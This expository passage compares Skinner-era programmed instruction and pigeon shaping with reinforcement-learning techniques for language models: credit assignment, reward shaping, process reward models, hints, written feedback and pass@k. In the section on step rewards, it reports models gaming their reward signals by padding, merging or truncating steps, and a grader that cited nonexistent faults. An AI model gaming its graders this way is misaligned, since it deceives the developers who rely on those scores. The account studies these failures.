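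The results sound impressive, since the pupils were a year younger than usual for the course and 90 per cent is a high rate of retention, but the trial had serious weaknesses. Maltby searched for a proper report in 1964 and could not find one, and the full account that Roanoke had promised was already late. The only statistical evidence in the available material was the share of pupils who beat the ninth-grade average, and those could have been the brightest children in the class. There was also no similar class taught in the ordinary way, so nobody can tell what the programme added.

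Even that one figure is uncertain. Maltby gives it as 43 per cent, which is not a whole number of pupils out of 34, whereas 41 per cent is 14 of them. The difference is small, but it suggests that the two accounts counted different pupils. Nine of the original 34 also missed the later test, and if they were mostly the weaker ones, its results overstate how much the class remembered.

The school superintendent said the pupils had no teacher, but most classes had one. Encyclopaedia Britannica Films, which supplied the materials, published glossy case histories of schools that used its programmes, and in all but one of them a teacher had helped the students. One of these teachers wrote that the algebra programme needed "a strong teacher". Maltby had heard talk of schools in Virginia that locked their machines in a cupboard after a year, but called this gossip.

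Another Virginia trial, in Norfolk, was somewhat better. Banghart and colleagues followed 195 fourth-graders in six classes through a year of mathematics, long enough for the novelty to wear off. Three classes used a programme for 30 to 40 minutes a day and scored significantly higher at the end than the three with ordinary textbooks. However, in the published account, the researchers did not explain how they had formed the classes or mention a test at the start. Teachers also took part in the instruction in the programmed classes.

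Dessart's experiment with infinite series compared a teacher-taught class with six programmed groups, using 80 pupils in all. The taught class averaged highest, at 41.8. It did significantly better than the branching-programme groups combined, but not significantly better than the groups that used Skinner's fixed sequence. Among the pupils who went through the fixed sequence once, those with a teacher's help averaged 31.3 and those without it 40.2. It seems unlikely that the teacher's help lowered scores that much. With about eleven pupils in a group, such differences can easily come from who happened to be in it.

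### Programmed courses against ordinary teaching

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, are more informative here than any single trial. James Kulik and colleagues carried out two that compared the examination results of students taught by programmed instruction with those of students who had ordinary teaching.

| Level | Year of the analysis | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|
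| College | 1980 | 0.24 |
| Secondary school | 1982 | 0.08 |

An effect size of 0.24 would move an average college student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. That gain is worth having if the programme costs no more than the lectures it replaces. An effect size of 0.08 would move an average secondary-school pupil to about the 53rd percentile, a gain few teachers would notice.

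Other kinds of self-paced teaching had a similar record in schools. *Individualized Systems of Instruction in Secondary Schools* (1983) combined 51 studies and found only a small effect on achievement, in both published and unpublished work. The systems did not significantly improve pupils' critical thinking, self-esteem or attitude to the subject. The paper calls the findings for colleges "strikingly different". College students may be better at working alone, but the averages cannot show that this explains the difference.

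They also can't show which part of a programme helped. A programmed course differs from ordinary teaching in its small steps, composed answers, feedback and self-pacing, and usually in its more careful planning. An average of 0.24 could come from any of these, or it could combine the effects of a useful part and a useless one.

Programmed instruction may have had more to offer in saving time. *Time* magazine also reported that a programmed logic course at Hamilton College cut class time by a third. If students learn the same amount in two thirds of the time, an effect size of zero on the examination is a good result. *The Effectiveness of Alternative Instructional Media*, a survey of research on teaching media, found relatively few significant differences in how well the media taught, and recommended testing whether programmed and computer instruction save time over longer periods and for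 more students.

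## Partial credit, hints and written feedback in AI training

Confirming answers adds little for students who are nearly always right. Language models in reinforcement learning have the opposite problem, because each answer gets a single score, which may be zero on every attempt at a hard question. Developers have therefore tried rewarding partial progress, starting the model partway through a solution, and training it on written criticism as well as scores.

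### Credit for every word

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of a long stretch of behaviour deserve credit for the reward that follows. GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question, normally gives every token in an attempt the same credit.

In an example from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen model trained with GRPO took 5,549 tokens to answer a multiple-choice chemistry question. It wrote "Wait" 25 times, repeated one calculation until it had done it four times, wrote that it was going in circles and picked the wrong option. The same model trained with the paper's method, which gives each token its own credit, picked the right option in 764 tokens. The researchers chose this example to illustrate their method, but that method's answers were also less than a third as long as GRPO's on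 average, and usually more accurate.

Pigeons can apparently pick up useless behaviour in a similar way. Skinner's 1948 paper *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* describes putting hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock presented food at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the birds did. Six of the eight developed clear rituals. One turned counter-clockwise two or three times between meals, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads like pendulums. Skinner argued that a bird repeats whatever it happened to be doing when the food appeared, which makes it more likely to be doing the same thing the next time food comes. One bird hopped from side to side more than 10,000 times after the food stopped.

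The comparison with language models is only partly fair. Nothing the pigeons did affected the food, whereas a right answer depends on what the model writes. If "Wait" is as common in wrong answers as in right ones, GRPO raises and lowers its probability about equally, and most of these changes cancel out over thousands of questions. A closer match is the experiment in which Qwen was rewarded at random and came to write code in nearly all its answers. Skinner similarly noticed that his clock in effect rewarded the few things pigeons often do 15 seconds after eating, so the birds' existing habits influenced which rituals they learned.

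Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) re-examined the experiment and disputed Skinner's explanation. Their alternative, which Timberlake and Lucas (1985) call the stimulus-substitution hypothesis, is that cues that regularly come before food start to trigger feeding behaviour, so the rituals can develop without accidental rewards. If so, the pigeons are a poor example of misplaced credit. GRPO has that problem either way, because it gives every token the same number.

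### When every attempt fails

A question teaches the model nothing if all its attempts get the same score. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, give the probability of this. If each of N attempts has a chance p of being right, it is:

pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ

With eight attempts per question, it works out as follows.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Chance that all eight score the same |
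|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 99% |

More attempts help, but they take more computation. At a 1 per cent success rate, 64 attempts still produce no right answer more than half the time. A trainer who waits for a pigeon to peck a dot before rewarding it has the same difficulty. Skinner solved this by first rewarding the pigeon for turning its head toward the dot.

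### Paying for progress

Reinforcement-learning researchers borrowed the word "shaping" for bonuses that reward progress before the task is complete. Badly chosen bonuses can change what the learner maximises. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a football-playing program that earns a bonus for touching the ball. It may learn to touch the ball repeatedly rather than to win.

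This has happened in practice. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's account of a simulated bicycle that earned reward for riding towards a goal but lost none for riding away. It rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid such loops. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might represent how close the learner is to the goal. A move from situation s to situation s′ then earns the bonus:

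F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. If γ is 1, later rewards count in full and the bonus is simply the change in potential. Over a path through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the bonuses add up to:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and leave only the potentials at the two ends. A path that returns to its starting point has the same potential at both ends, so its bonuses sum to zero.

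An example adapted from Klassen's slides has four places in a row, followed by a goal. Each move between places subtracts 1 point, and the final move into the goal adds 100. A naive designer adds 3 points for every move forward between places. A more careful one assigns the places potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also 9, so that moving back a place takes away the 3 points gained by moving forward.

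| Route | No bonus | Naive bonus | Bonus from potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first place straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One place forward and back again | −2 | +1 | −2 |

With the naive bonus, the bicycle earns more from 107 round trips than from riding to the goal, and it can keep going back and forth forever. If the bonus is based on potentials instead, each round trip loses 2 points, the same as with no bonus.

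*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that if γ is less than 1, the bonuses over a path add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). On an endless path, the first term shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every strategy, so the bonuses don't change which strategy is best. Single moves in a loop can still earn a bonus, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but looping cannot raise the total.

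Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus for moves that lacks this form will, in some tasks, give the highest total reward to a worse strategy. A designer would need to know more about the task to rule this out.

A good potential estimates how much reward the learner can still expect from each situation. If the estimate is perfect, any mistake immediately lowers the learner's score, so the learner only has to look one move ahead. But a designer who could write a perfect estimate would already have solved the task.

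Skinner's shaping deals with loops differently. A trainer cannot take food back when the pigeon turns away, so they stop rewarding head-turns once the bird makes them reliably. Ng's bonus can stay in place throughout training because the agent loses reward each time it retreats.

### Marking each step of a solution

For a half-written mathematical solution, a natural potential is the chance that the model will finish it correctly. One can estimate this by having the model complete the solution many times. If 3 of 10 completions starting just before a step are correct, and 6 of 10 starting just after it are, the step earns a reward of 0.3. This measures whether the step helps the model reach the right answer. It doesn't establish whether the step is valid, because the model may recover from an invalid step or make a mistake after a valid one.

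Much of the research instead focuses on whether each step is correct. A process reward model is a network trained to grade the steps of a solution. Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023 did influential early work on these models. Lightman's team collected 800,000 human judgements of steps in solutions to 12,000 problems, or about 67 per problem, which makes the method expensive to extend.

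*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human markers with a language model. The researchers took 8,000 mathematical problems, generated eight solutions to each, and had the model check every solution 16 times. A majority vote decided whether each step was labelled correct. The researchers also marked 788 steps themselves without seeing these labels. Their marks matched the majority vote on 89 per cent of those steps, and a single check on 76 per cent.

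They then trained process reward models on different sets of labels and tested how well each could find the first mistake in a solution. The model trained on majority-vote labels scored 67.5, while one trained on labels from a checker given the correct final answer scored 66.4. According to Rahman and colleagues, having the answer made the checker accept faulty steps in solutions that ended correctly and reject sound steps in solutions that did not. The difference is small, but it suggests that a step marker can also judge reasoning by whether the final answer is right.

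Finally, they used these models to reward a small Qwen mathematics model.

| Source of the reward | Average score on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.5% |
| Answer key | 43.9% |
| Process reward model that marks each step | 44.1% |
| Process reward model that explains each mark | 47.4% |

In these runs, the process reward model went through the steps and then gave a single yes or no for the whole solution, so the gain cannot have come from rewarding steps separately. Marking the steps without explanations worked barely better than using the answer key, and most of the improvement came from having the process reward model explain its judgements. Some of the tests are also very small. On the 2024 AIME, the best model got just one more of the 30 questions right than the answer-key version.

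However, the researchers ran the control that earlier results with Qwen made necessary, rewarding the model by coin flips, and found no improvement. They had trained the model on 113,000 worked solutions before reinforcement learning, which perhaps gave it the format and habits that random rewards had brought out in other experiments.

### How step rewards go wrong

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one formula for rewarding steps directly. If q is the process reward model's estimate of the probability that a step is correct, the reward for that step is log q, which is zero when q is 1 and negative when q is lower. If training adds these rewards up, ten steps with a q of 0.9 each receive a total of −1.05, while a single such step receives −0.11. The model being trained can therefore raise its score by writing fewer steps.

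Averaging the step scores has the opposite weakness, because it can reward unnecessary steps. If two of four steps are correct, the average is 50 per cent. Adding six trivially true steps raises it to 80 per cent without bringing the solution any closer.

Models do find such loopholes. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a Qwen model trained only on a process reward model's scores eventually wrote a single step and stopped. In another run, it put the whole solution into one long step. Rahman and colleagues also saw models merge or pad their steps, and sometimes append a problem they had already solved. The researchers responded with strict format rules that gave no reward to a solution with more than one final answer or with anything after it.

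*Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns of a subtler failure, in which the process reward model rewards plausible steps and the language model learns to sound correct while becoming less reliable. The same problem arises when a judge scores whole answers, but scoring each step gives the language model many more judgements to exploit.

Rewarding each step for the change in potential, meaning the estimated chance of success, would prevent padding, because a step that leaves the estimate unchanged gets no reward. A persuasive but useless step could still raise the estimate and be rewarded. But if every finished solution has the same final potential, the model loses that extra reward by the end, and the total depends only on whether the answer passes. This guarantees which strategy gets the most reward, but not which one the model will have found when training stops.

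### A grader for whole proofs

Proofs written in ordinary language cannot be checked against an answer key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade them. Mathematicians scored sample proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if they had minor gaps, and 0 if fundamentally flawed. The model had to list any faults in a proof and then score it, and its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematicians'.

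The grader could earn this reward in full by giving 0 to a proof that deserved 0, even if the fault it cited did not exist. As with Skinner's neon tube frame, it was possible to give the correct answer without reasoning correctly.

DeepSeek's researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the faults the grader reported were real, and multiplied the grader's reward by the second model's score. The average quality of the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for proofs remained as accurate. But the second model also measured this improvement, so some of it may come from the grader learning to write reports which that model scores highly.

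The model that wrote the proofs also had to assess them. The proof's score made up 76 per cent of the model's reward, and the accuracy of the self-assessment made up the other 24 per cent. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earned 1. A worthless proof earned 0.24 if the self-assessment reported the faults and nothing if it rated the proof complete. Without this training, the model tended to rate its proofs correct even when the grader easily found faults.

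The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts marked these proofs, so fooling the grader used in training cannot explain the results. Other systems have since done better at the Olympiad. The results also depended on a large search, which started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 reports on each proof, then revised the proofs for up to 16 rounds. The results therefore do not show how much of the success came from training with the grader.

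### Starting partway through a solution

Another way to get some successes on a hard problem is to give the model the beginning of an expert's solution. The model writes the rest and earns the usual reward if the final answer is right. Song and colleagues list several such methods.

If a solution has ten steps and the model has an even chance of getting each one right, it will complete the whole solution about once in a thousand attempts.

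| Steps given to the model | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Five | 3% | 22% |
| Seven | 12.5% | 66% |
| Nine | 50% | 99% |

The trainer can begin by giving the model the first nine steps of a ten-step solution. Once the model usually completes the tenth, the trainer gives only eight, and so on until the model starts from the question alone. At each stage the model needs to learn only one new step, because it has already practised the rest.

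This method is similar to fading, but it removes help from the end of the solution backwards, while Skinner removed letters throughout his lines of verse. It is closer to backward chaining in animal training, in which the animal learns the last act of a sequence first.

A hint can also give the answer away. If the model is given nine of the ten steps and they already contain the final number, it can earn the reward by copying that number. Even if the model doesn't copy, its success shows only that it can continue a good start, and finding that start may be the hardest part of the problem. Training therefore has to withdraw the hints.

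Song and colleagues tested a different kind of temporary help, and their results show why withdrawing it matters. Their model answered a question, read a criticism of its answer and tried again, and ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded both attempts. On Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about people who always lie or always tell the truth, the model learned to use the criticism, but its first attempts scored 35 per cent, slightly worse than the 37 per cent from training without criticism. On a puzzle called Binary Matrix, however, the same training raised first-attempt scores from 13 to 95 per cent, so models trained with help can become dependent on it but do not always.

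### Training on written criticism

Written criticism can explain what was wrong with an answer that a numerical score only marks as poor. Tayal and colleagues arrange training methods by how much of the criticism they keep, from all of it to a single number.

Song and colleagues developed two ways to use criticism to improve a model's first attempt. In one, the model revises its answer after reading the criticism and is then trained to give good revisions in response to the original question alone. In the other, the model also learns to predict the criticism. The table gives first-attempt scores from tests without criticism.

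| Task | Before training | Score only | Learning from revisions | Learning to predict criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 6% | 37% | 80% | 88% |
| Shortest Path (a route puzzle) | 3% | 39% | 83% | 91% |
| MATH-500 | 38% | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

The gains were very large on the puzzles, where the training and test questions were very similar, and small on the mathematics tests. The criticism came from a model with about 30 times as many weights as the learner, so the learner may have benefited from the larger model's knowledge as well as from the written form of the feedback. When the researchers replaced the criticism with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, learning from revisions worked less well. This shows that the content of the criticism mattered, but the replacement also removed the larger model's knowledge.

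Hübotter and colleagues avoid this problem because their model learns from its own reading of the feedback. In one example, it has to write a program that lists the numbers up to n, and the feedback then tells it to leave out n itself. The training program feeds the feedback back into the model and recalculates how probable each token of the original answer now is. Each token's credit is:

log(probability with the feedback ÷ probability without it)

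A token whose probability falls from 80 to 20 per cent gets a credit of −1.39, and one whose probability does not change gets zero. In the example, nearly all the negative credit goes to the few tokens that made the list run up to n.

On a set of competitive programming problems, this method raised an 8-billion-weight model's score from 27.9 to 48.8 per cent, while GRPO reached 41.2 per cent. Part of the advantage came from the feedback itself, because the method still beat GRPO, though by less, when the researchers averaged the credit so that every token in an answer got the same amount.

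The method also works when the only feedback is a score, by using one of the model's successful attempts as feedback on its failed ones. Across science questions and tool use, it averaged 70.2 per cent, compared with 66.6 for GRPO, though GRPO did better on biology. When every attempt fails, there is no successful attempt to use, but a program that crashes still produces an error message that can serve as feedback. On programming problems that the model almost never solved, the method needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to find solutions.

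The researchers also compared kinds of feedback in somewhat shorter training runs on the programming problems.

| What the model saw when judging its attempt | Score after training |
|---|---|
| Error messages and failed tests | 39.9% |
| One of its own correct solutions, if it had one | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus a copy of its original attempt | 44.5% |

Adding the original attempt made things worse, because it tied the model too closely to what it had already written.

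A model can learn from written feedback without a score. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, trained a model to write answers that match a given review. To get a good answer, the user asks for one that would deserve praise. This model averaged 38.7 per cent across five mathematics tests, while a model trained with GRPO on scores from the same reviewer averaged 38.4. Written feedback therefore worked as well as scores here, but not clearly better. When the reviews praised concise answers, the answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable, until the researchers removed comments about length.

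Written feedback seems most useful where one number has to cover many qualities. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate people in ten tasks, such as playing a character or negotiating. The model averaged 0.726 when trained with written feedback and 0.678 when trained with scores alone. Training with written feedback gave slightly worse results on two tasks, one of which was imitating schoolchildren's mistakes in mathematics.

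### Why students and models may gain for different reasons

Students also learned more from seeing the right answer than from reading "right" or "wrong". *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why more informative feedback should help. In the paper's example, a learner has to find the right sequence of reasoning steps, like the code of a combination lock. Suppose there are five steps with ten possibilities each.

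| Feedback after each attempt | How the difficulty grows | With five steps and ten possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole sequence is right | possibilities ^ steps | 100,000 |
| Where the first mistake is | possibilities × steps | 50 |
| The correction of the first mistake | steps | 5 |
| The whole solution | constant | 1 |

The figures in the last column are rough measures of difficulty, not predictions of how many attempts a real learner needs. The theory assumes a learner that understands the feedback and uses it to rule out possibilities. That describes an attentive student fairly well, and also a language model that reads feedback in its prompt, but not training in which a score of 0 changes a model's weights.

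A student who reads "wrong" can go back over the question or try to remember what the passage said. In GRPO, the model never gets its score as input, so it can't use the score to work out where it went wrong. A bare score therefore seems even less useful to a model than to a student.

In another respect, though, the score is more useful than telling a student "wrong", which gives no direction. GRPO compares eight attempts, which is more like handing back eight of a student's own solutions with the correct ones marked. When all eight attempts fail, the score is most like simple "right or wrong" feedback, and the model learns nothing, whereas a student might at least look the answer up.

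The tests also differ. In most of the feedback experiments, students later answered questions about the same facts, so they could succeed by remembering the correction. The models faced new problems, where remembering an old solution would seldom help. Phye and Sanders's students remembered the answers they had seen but did no better on new analogies, so the two kinds of gain may not have the same cause.

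Training on written feedback comes closer to the student's situation, because the model has to interpret the words before they can change its weights. More capable models do this better. Hübotter and colleagues found that their method's advantage over GRPO shrank in smaller models, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights did worse with written feedback than with scores alone. Combining the two worked best for another very small model.

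## Whether reward creates abilities or selects existing ones

Reward can strengthen only behaviour that occurs, so developers give models hints on problems the models never solve unaided. Yet Skinner's pigeons did things that no pigeon had done before, which shows that rewarding existing behaviour can lead to new behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether this also happens when developers train language models with reinforcement learning.

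### How a pigeon comes to do something new

In his 1953 book *Science and Human Behavior*, Skinner describes teaching a pigeon to hold its head high. The trainer watches how high the bird usually holds its head, then gives food whenever the head rises above a line it crosses only occasionally. Soon the head is above the line most of the time, and sometimes well above it. The trainer then raises the line.

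Some invented numbers show why this works. Suppose the height of the bird's head follows a bell curve with an average of 20 centimetres and a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The head would then be at 26 centimetres or higher in about one in a billion observations. If food rewards raise the average to 24 centimetres and the spread stays the same, that becomes about one in 44. The trainer rewarded only heights the bird had already reached, but each reward shifted the range of heights it was likely to reach next.

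Skinner noted that the chance of the final response may be zero at the start. He called it new because it would never have appeared without the stages in between. He also compared the trainer to a sculptor with a lump of clay, whose statue is plainly new even though nobody can point to the moment when it appeared.

James Holland applied the same reasoning to long sequences in his 1960 paper. A pigeon trainer has to build a long sequence link by link, and a teacher likewise cannot withhold all reward until a student can explain an entire psychology course.

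Suppose a trainer wants a bird to step on a pedal, turn in a circle and then peck a disk. The trainer can teach the last act first, by giving the bird food when it pecks the disk while a green light is on. Once the bird does this reliably, the green light has come before food so often that it becomes a reward itself, and the trainer can use it to reinforce turning. A red light that signals when turning will switch on the green light can then reinforce stepping on the pedal. Each act puts the bird in a situation where it has already learned what to do next. Without this training, if each act had a one in a hundred chance of coming next, the bird would produce all three in the right order about once in a million attempts.

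The sequence is new, even though the bird could always step, turn and peck. Similarly, even an original proof from a language model consists of tokens that the model already uses, so whether an answer counts as new has to depend on how likely the model was to put those tokens together.

### Many attempts at one problem

Sceptics say that reinforcement learning only selects among solutions the model could already produce. This kind of selection differs from multiple choice. A student at Pressey's machine chose from four printed answers, whereas a language model normally composes every answer itself, both before and after training. Training changes how often it composes each kind of answer. Similarly, a student who goes from solving one equation in ten to solving nine in ten has improved without choosing from a set of options.

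To find out what a model could already do, researchers let it try the same problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance p of being right, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves the first on 10 per cent of attempts and the second on 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first on 90 per cent and never solves the second.

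| Attempts allowed at each problem | Average success before training | Average success after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 50 | 82% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

On a single try, training makes the model more than seven times as successful. With 14 or more tries, the untrained model does better because it still occasionally solves the second problem. Both descriptions of the training are correct, and which one matters depends on how many tries the user gets.

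In practice nobody knows p, so researchers generate n answers, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random draw of k answers from the n would include a correct one:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Putting c/n into the simpler formula would give estimates that are too low on average.

### When the untrained model catches up

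Much of the current dispute started with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

| Task | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
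| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a 14-billion-weight Qwen model that had learned from DeepSeek R1's answers | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with pictures | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

The trained models did better when given one try, but the starting models generally overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, the starting model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 points at 128 tries. Two models known for good AIME results began nearly 30 points ahead of their starting models but eventually lost the lead.

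The researchers also followed a 7-billion-weight Qwen model through one training run, with 2,000 problems for practice and 821 similar ones held back.

| Training steps | Practice problems, one try | Practice problems, 256 tries | New problems, one try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
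| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, one-try success rose by another 16 points on the practice problems but by only 3 on the new ones, so most of the later improvement was probably specific to the practice problems. Meanwhile, success within 256 tries on the new problems fell by more than 4 points.

For the most part, the trained models solved only some of the problems that the starting models could solve. Of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, a 7-billion-weight starting model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had never solved.

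The loss did not happen everywhere. When Yue and colleagues compared six training methods, all six finished slightly above the starting model on MATH-500 at 256 tries, though the starting model's score of 96.2 per cent left little room for improvement. One method was slightly ahead of the starting model on all three sets of problems. At least for the shorter runs, these results are therefore better described as little or no gain in what the model can solve than as a loss.

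By contrast, a Qwen model trained to imitate the written solutions of a stronger model, DeepSeek R1, far outperformed its starting model, however many tries each was given. R1's solutions could show it approaches that it would hardly ever have tried, whereas in reinforcement learning it would have had only its own attempts to learn from.

### Lucky guesses

Pass@k can make a model look more able than it is, because with enough attempts a guess is likely to be right. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would have a 23 per cent chance of hitting the answer within 256 tries and 64 per cent within 1,024, the number Yue and colleagues allowed on this test. A model that had narrowed the answer down to 20 numbers and then guessed would almost certainly get it within 256 tries. Training that replaced such guesses with one consistent wrong method would lower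 pass@256 without destroying any ability.

The researchers knew this and read the working behind rare successes. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, the starting model solved each of 25 questions in less than 5 per cent of its attempts. For 24 of them, at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. On the AIME, the researchers first removed questions that the model could guess without any working, which left 18 of the 30. The starting model solved seven of these, each only rarely. The researchers could judge the reasoning for six of the seven, and five had at least one sound solution. The trained model did about as well on both tests. These numbers are small, especially for the AIME, but the programming results support the same conclusion, and a program seldom passes a full set of tests by luck.

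A more thorough remedy is to score the reasoning as well as the answer. If a model gives the right answer 2 per cent of the time but reasons soundly in only a quarter of those cases, scoring both lowers its pass@256 from 99 to 72 per cent. This can favour the trained model if its right answers rest on sound reasoning more often. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that studies using such measures have reached more favourable conclusions about reinforcement learning. Xumeng Wen and colleagues, for example, argued in 2025 that verifiable rewards can extend a model's reasoning ability. Yue's hand-checked examples are only a partial answer to this, because they show that sound solutions existed but not how common they were across the whole test.

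### When a small chance is no chance

A language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so in principle it can already write any text, including a proof that nobody has found. Suppose a proof has 200 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 50 per cent, given the tokens before it. The chance of writing the whole proof is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. A computer that had made a billion attempts a second since the Big Bang would almost certainly have failed every time. If such a chance counted as an existing ability, no training could ever add one, and the dispute would be settled by definition.

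Yue and colleagues accept that success after an astronomically large number of tries would prove nothing, but point out that their starting models succeed within 128 or 1,024. The practical limit is much lower during training, because the model usually gets only a few tries at each problem and learns nothing from that problem if they all fail.

Cai and colleagues used this limit to choose what to teach. They let each model try every problem up to 256 times, then picked ten problems that it solved only after many tries and ten that were slightly too hard for it. The model learned to imitate a stronger model's solutions to these 20 problems, then underwent ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers repeated the procedure three times with five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. On average, success within 256 tries rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement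 learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

A teacher supplied solutions, so this is poor evidence that reward creates abilities by itself. But 20 examples a round is very little teaching. The examples may have worked much like the early stages of pigeon training, by making some success likely enough for reward to reinforce it.

Longer training may be another route to new abilities. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve, which seems to contradict the result of Yue's long run. One difference may be the supply of problems. By step 450, Yue's model had gone through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times, which would encourage any learner to settle on a few habits. Yue's team also found that using 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 slightly improved success over many tries, though the starting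 model still did better in the end. They left open whether much larger runs would change this.

### Putting known skills together

Holland's pigeon sequence suggests looking for new abilities in combinations of existing ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with artificial rules for changing strings of letters, so the model could not have seen the answers on the web. For example, one rule might reverse a string and another might double every letter. Together they would turn "cat" into "tac" and then "ttaacc".

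The model first learned the single rules by next-word prediction. Reinforcement learning on single rules then improved its use of those rules but did not teach it to combine them, whereas reinforcement learning on simple combinations did. Yuan and colleagues report that the model could then apply pairs of rules it had never seen together, and longer chains than any in its training. The ability to combine rules also transferred to a different task, provided the model had already learned that task's separate skills. Next-word training on the same data did not produce either result.

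Yuan and colleagues argue that sceptics reached a pessimistic conclusion because they tested problems that the starting model already did well on when given many tries, and reward can hardly add an ability that is already there. This criticism is reasonable for MATH-500, where Yue's starting model reached 96 per cent, but less so for the harder problems, about a third of which the model never solved.

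*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that models need to practise combinations. In one task, a model starts with the list 1, 2, 3, inserts 4 at position 2, deletes the item at position 0 and inserts 5 at position 1, counting positions from zero. The correct result is 2, 5, 4, 3. Models that had practised only single insertions and deletions improved little or not at all on such sequences. Models that had practised the sequences improved on them, and usually did about as well on single steps as the models that had practised only those.

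Small errors explain part of this. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes 30 steps without error only 21 per cent of the time. A list that has already been changed ten times may also look unlike anything the model saw in single-step practice. Holland's method avoids this second problem because the pigeon practises each link from where the previous one leaves it.

Combining skills still sometimes fails. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small Qwen model arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap round after 10, so 7 + 10 = 6. They also replaced the digits with shuffled symbols. In some problems the model had to carry out a list of operations, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number. For example, if adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number gives 3, one can work forwards by writing x + 4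 = 3 and solving it, or backwards by subtracting 1 and then 3 from 3. Both methods give 10.

The researchers had the model imitate forward solutions, backward solutions or a mixture. They then gave it harder problems and rewarded only correct final answers.

| Solutions the model had imitated | Calculating the result, before and after reward | Finding the starting number, before and after reward |
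|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

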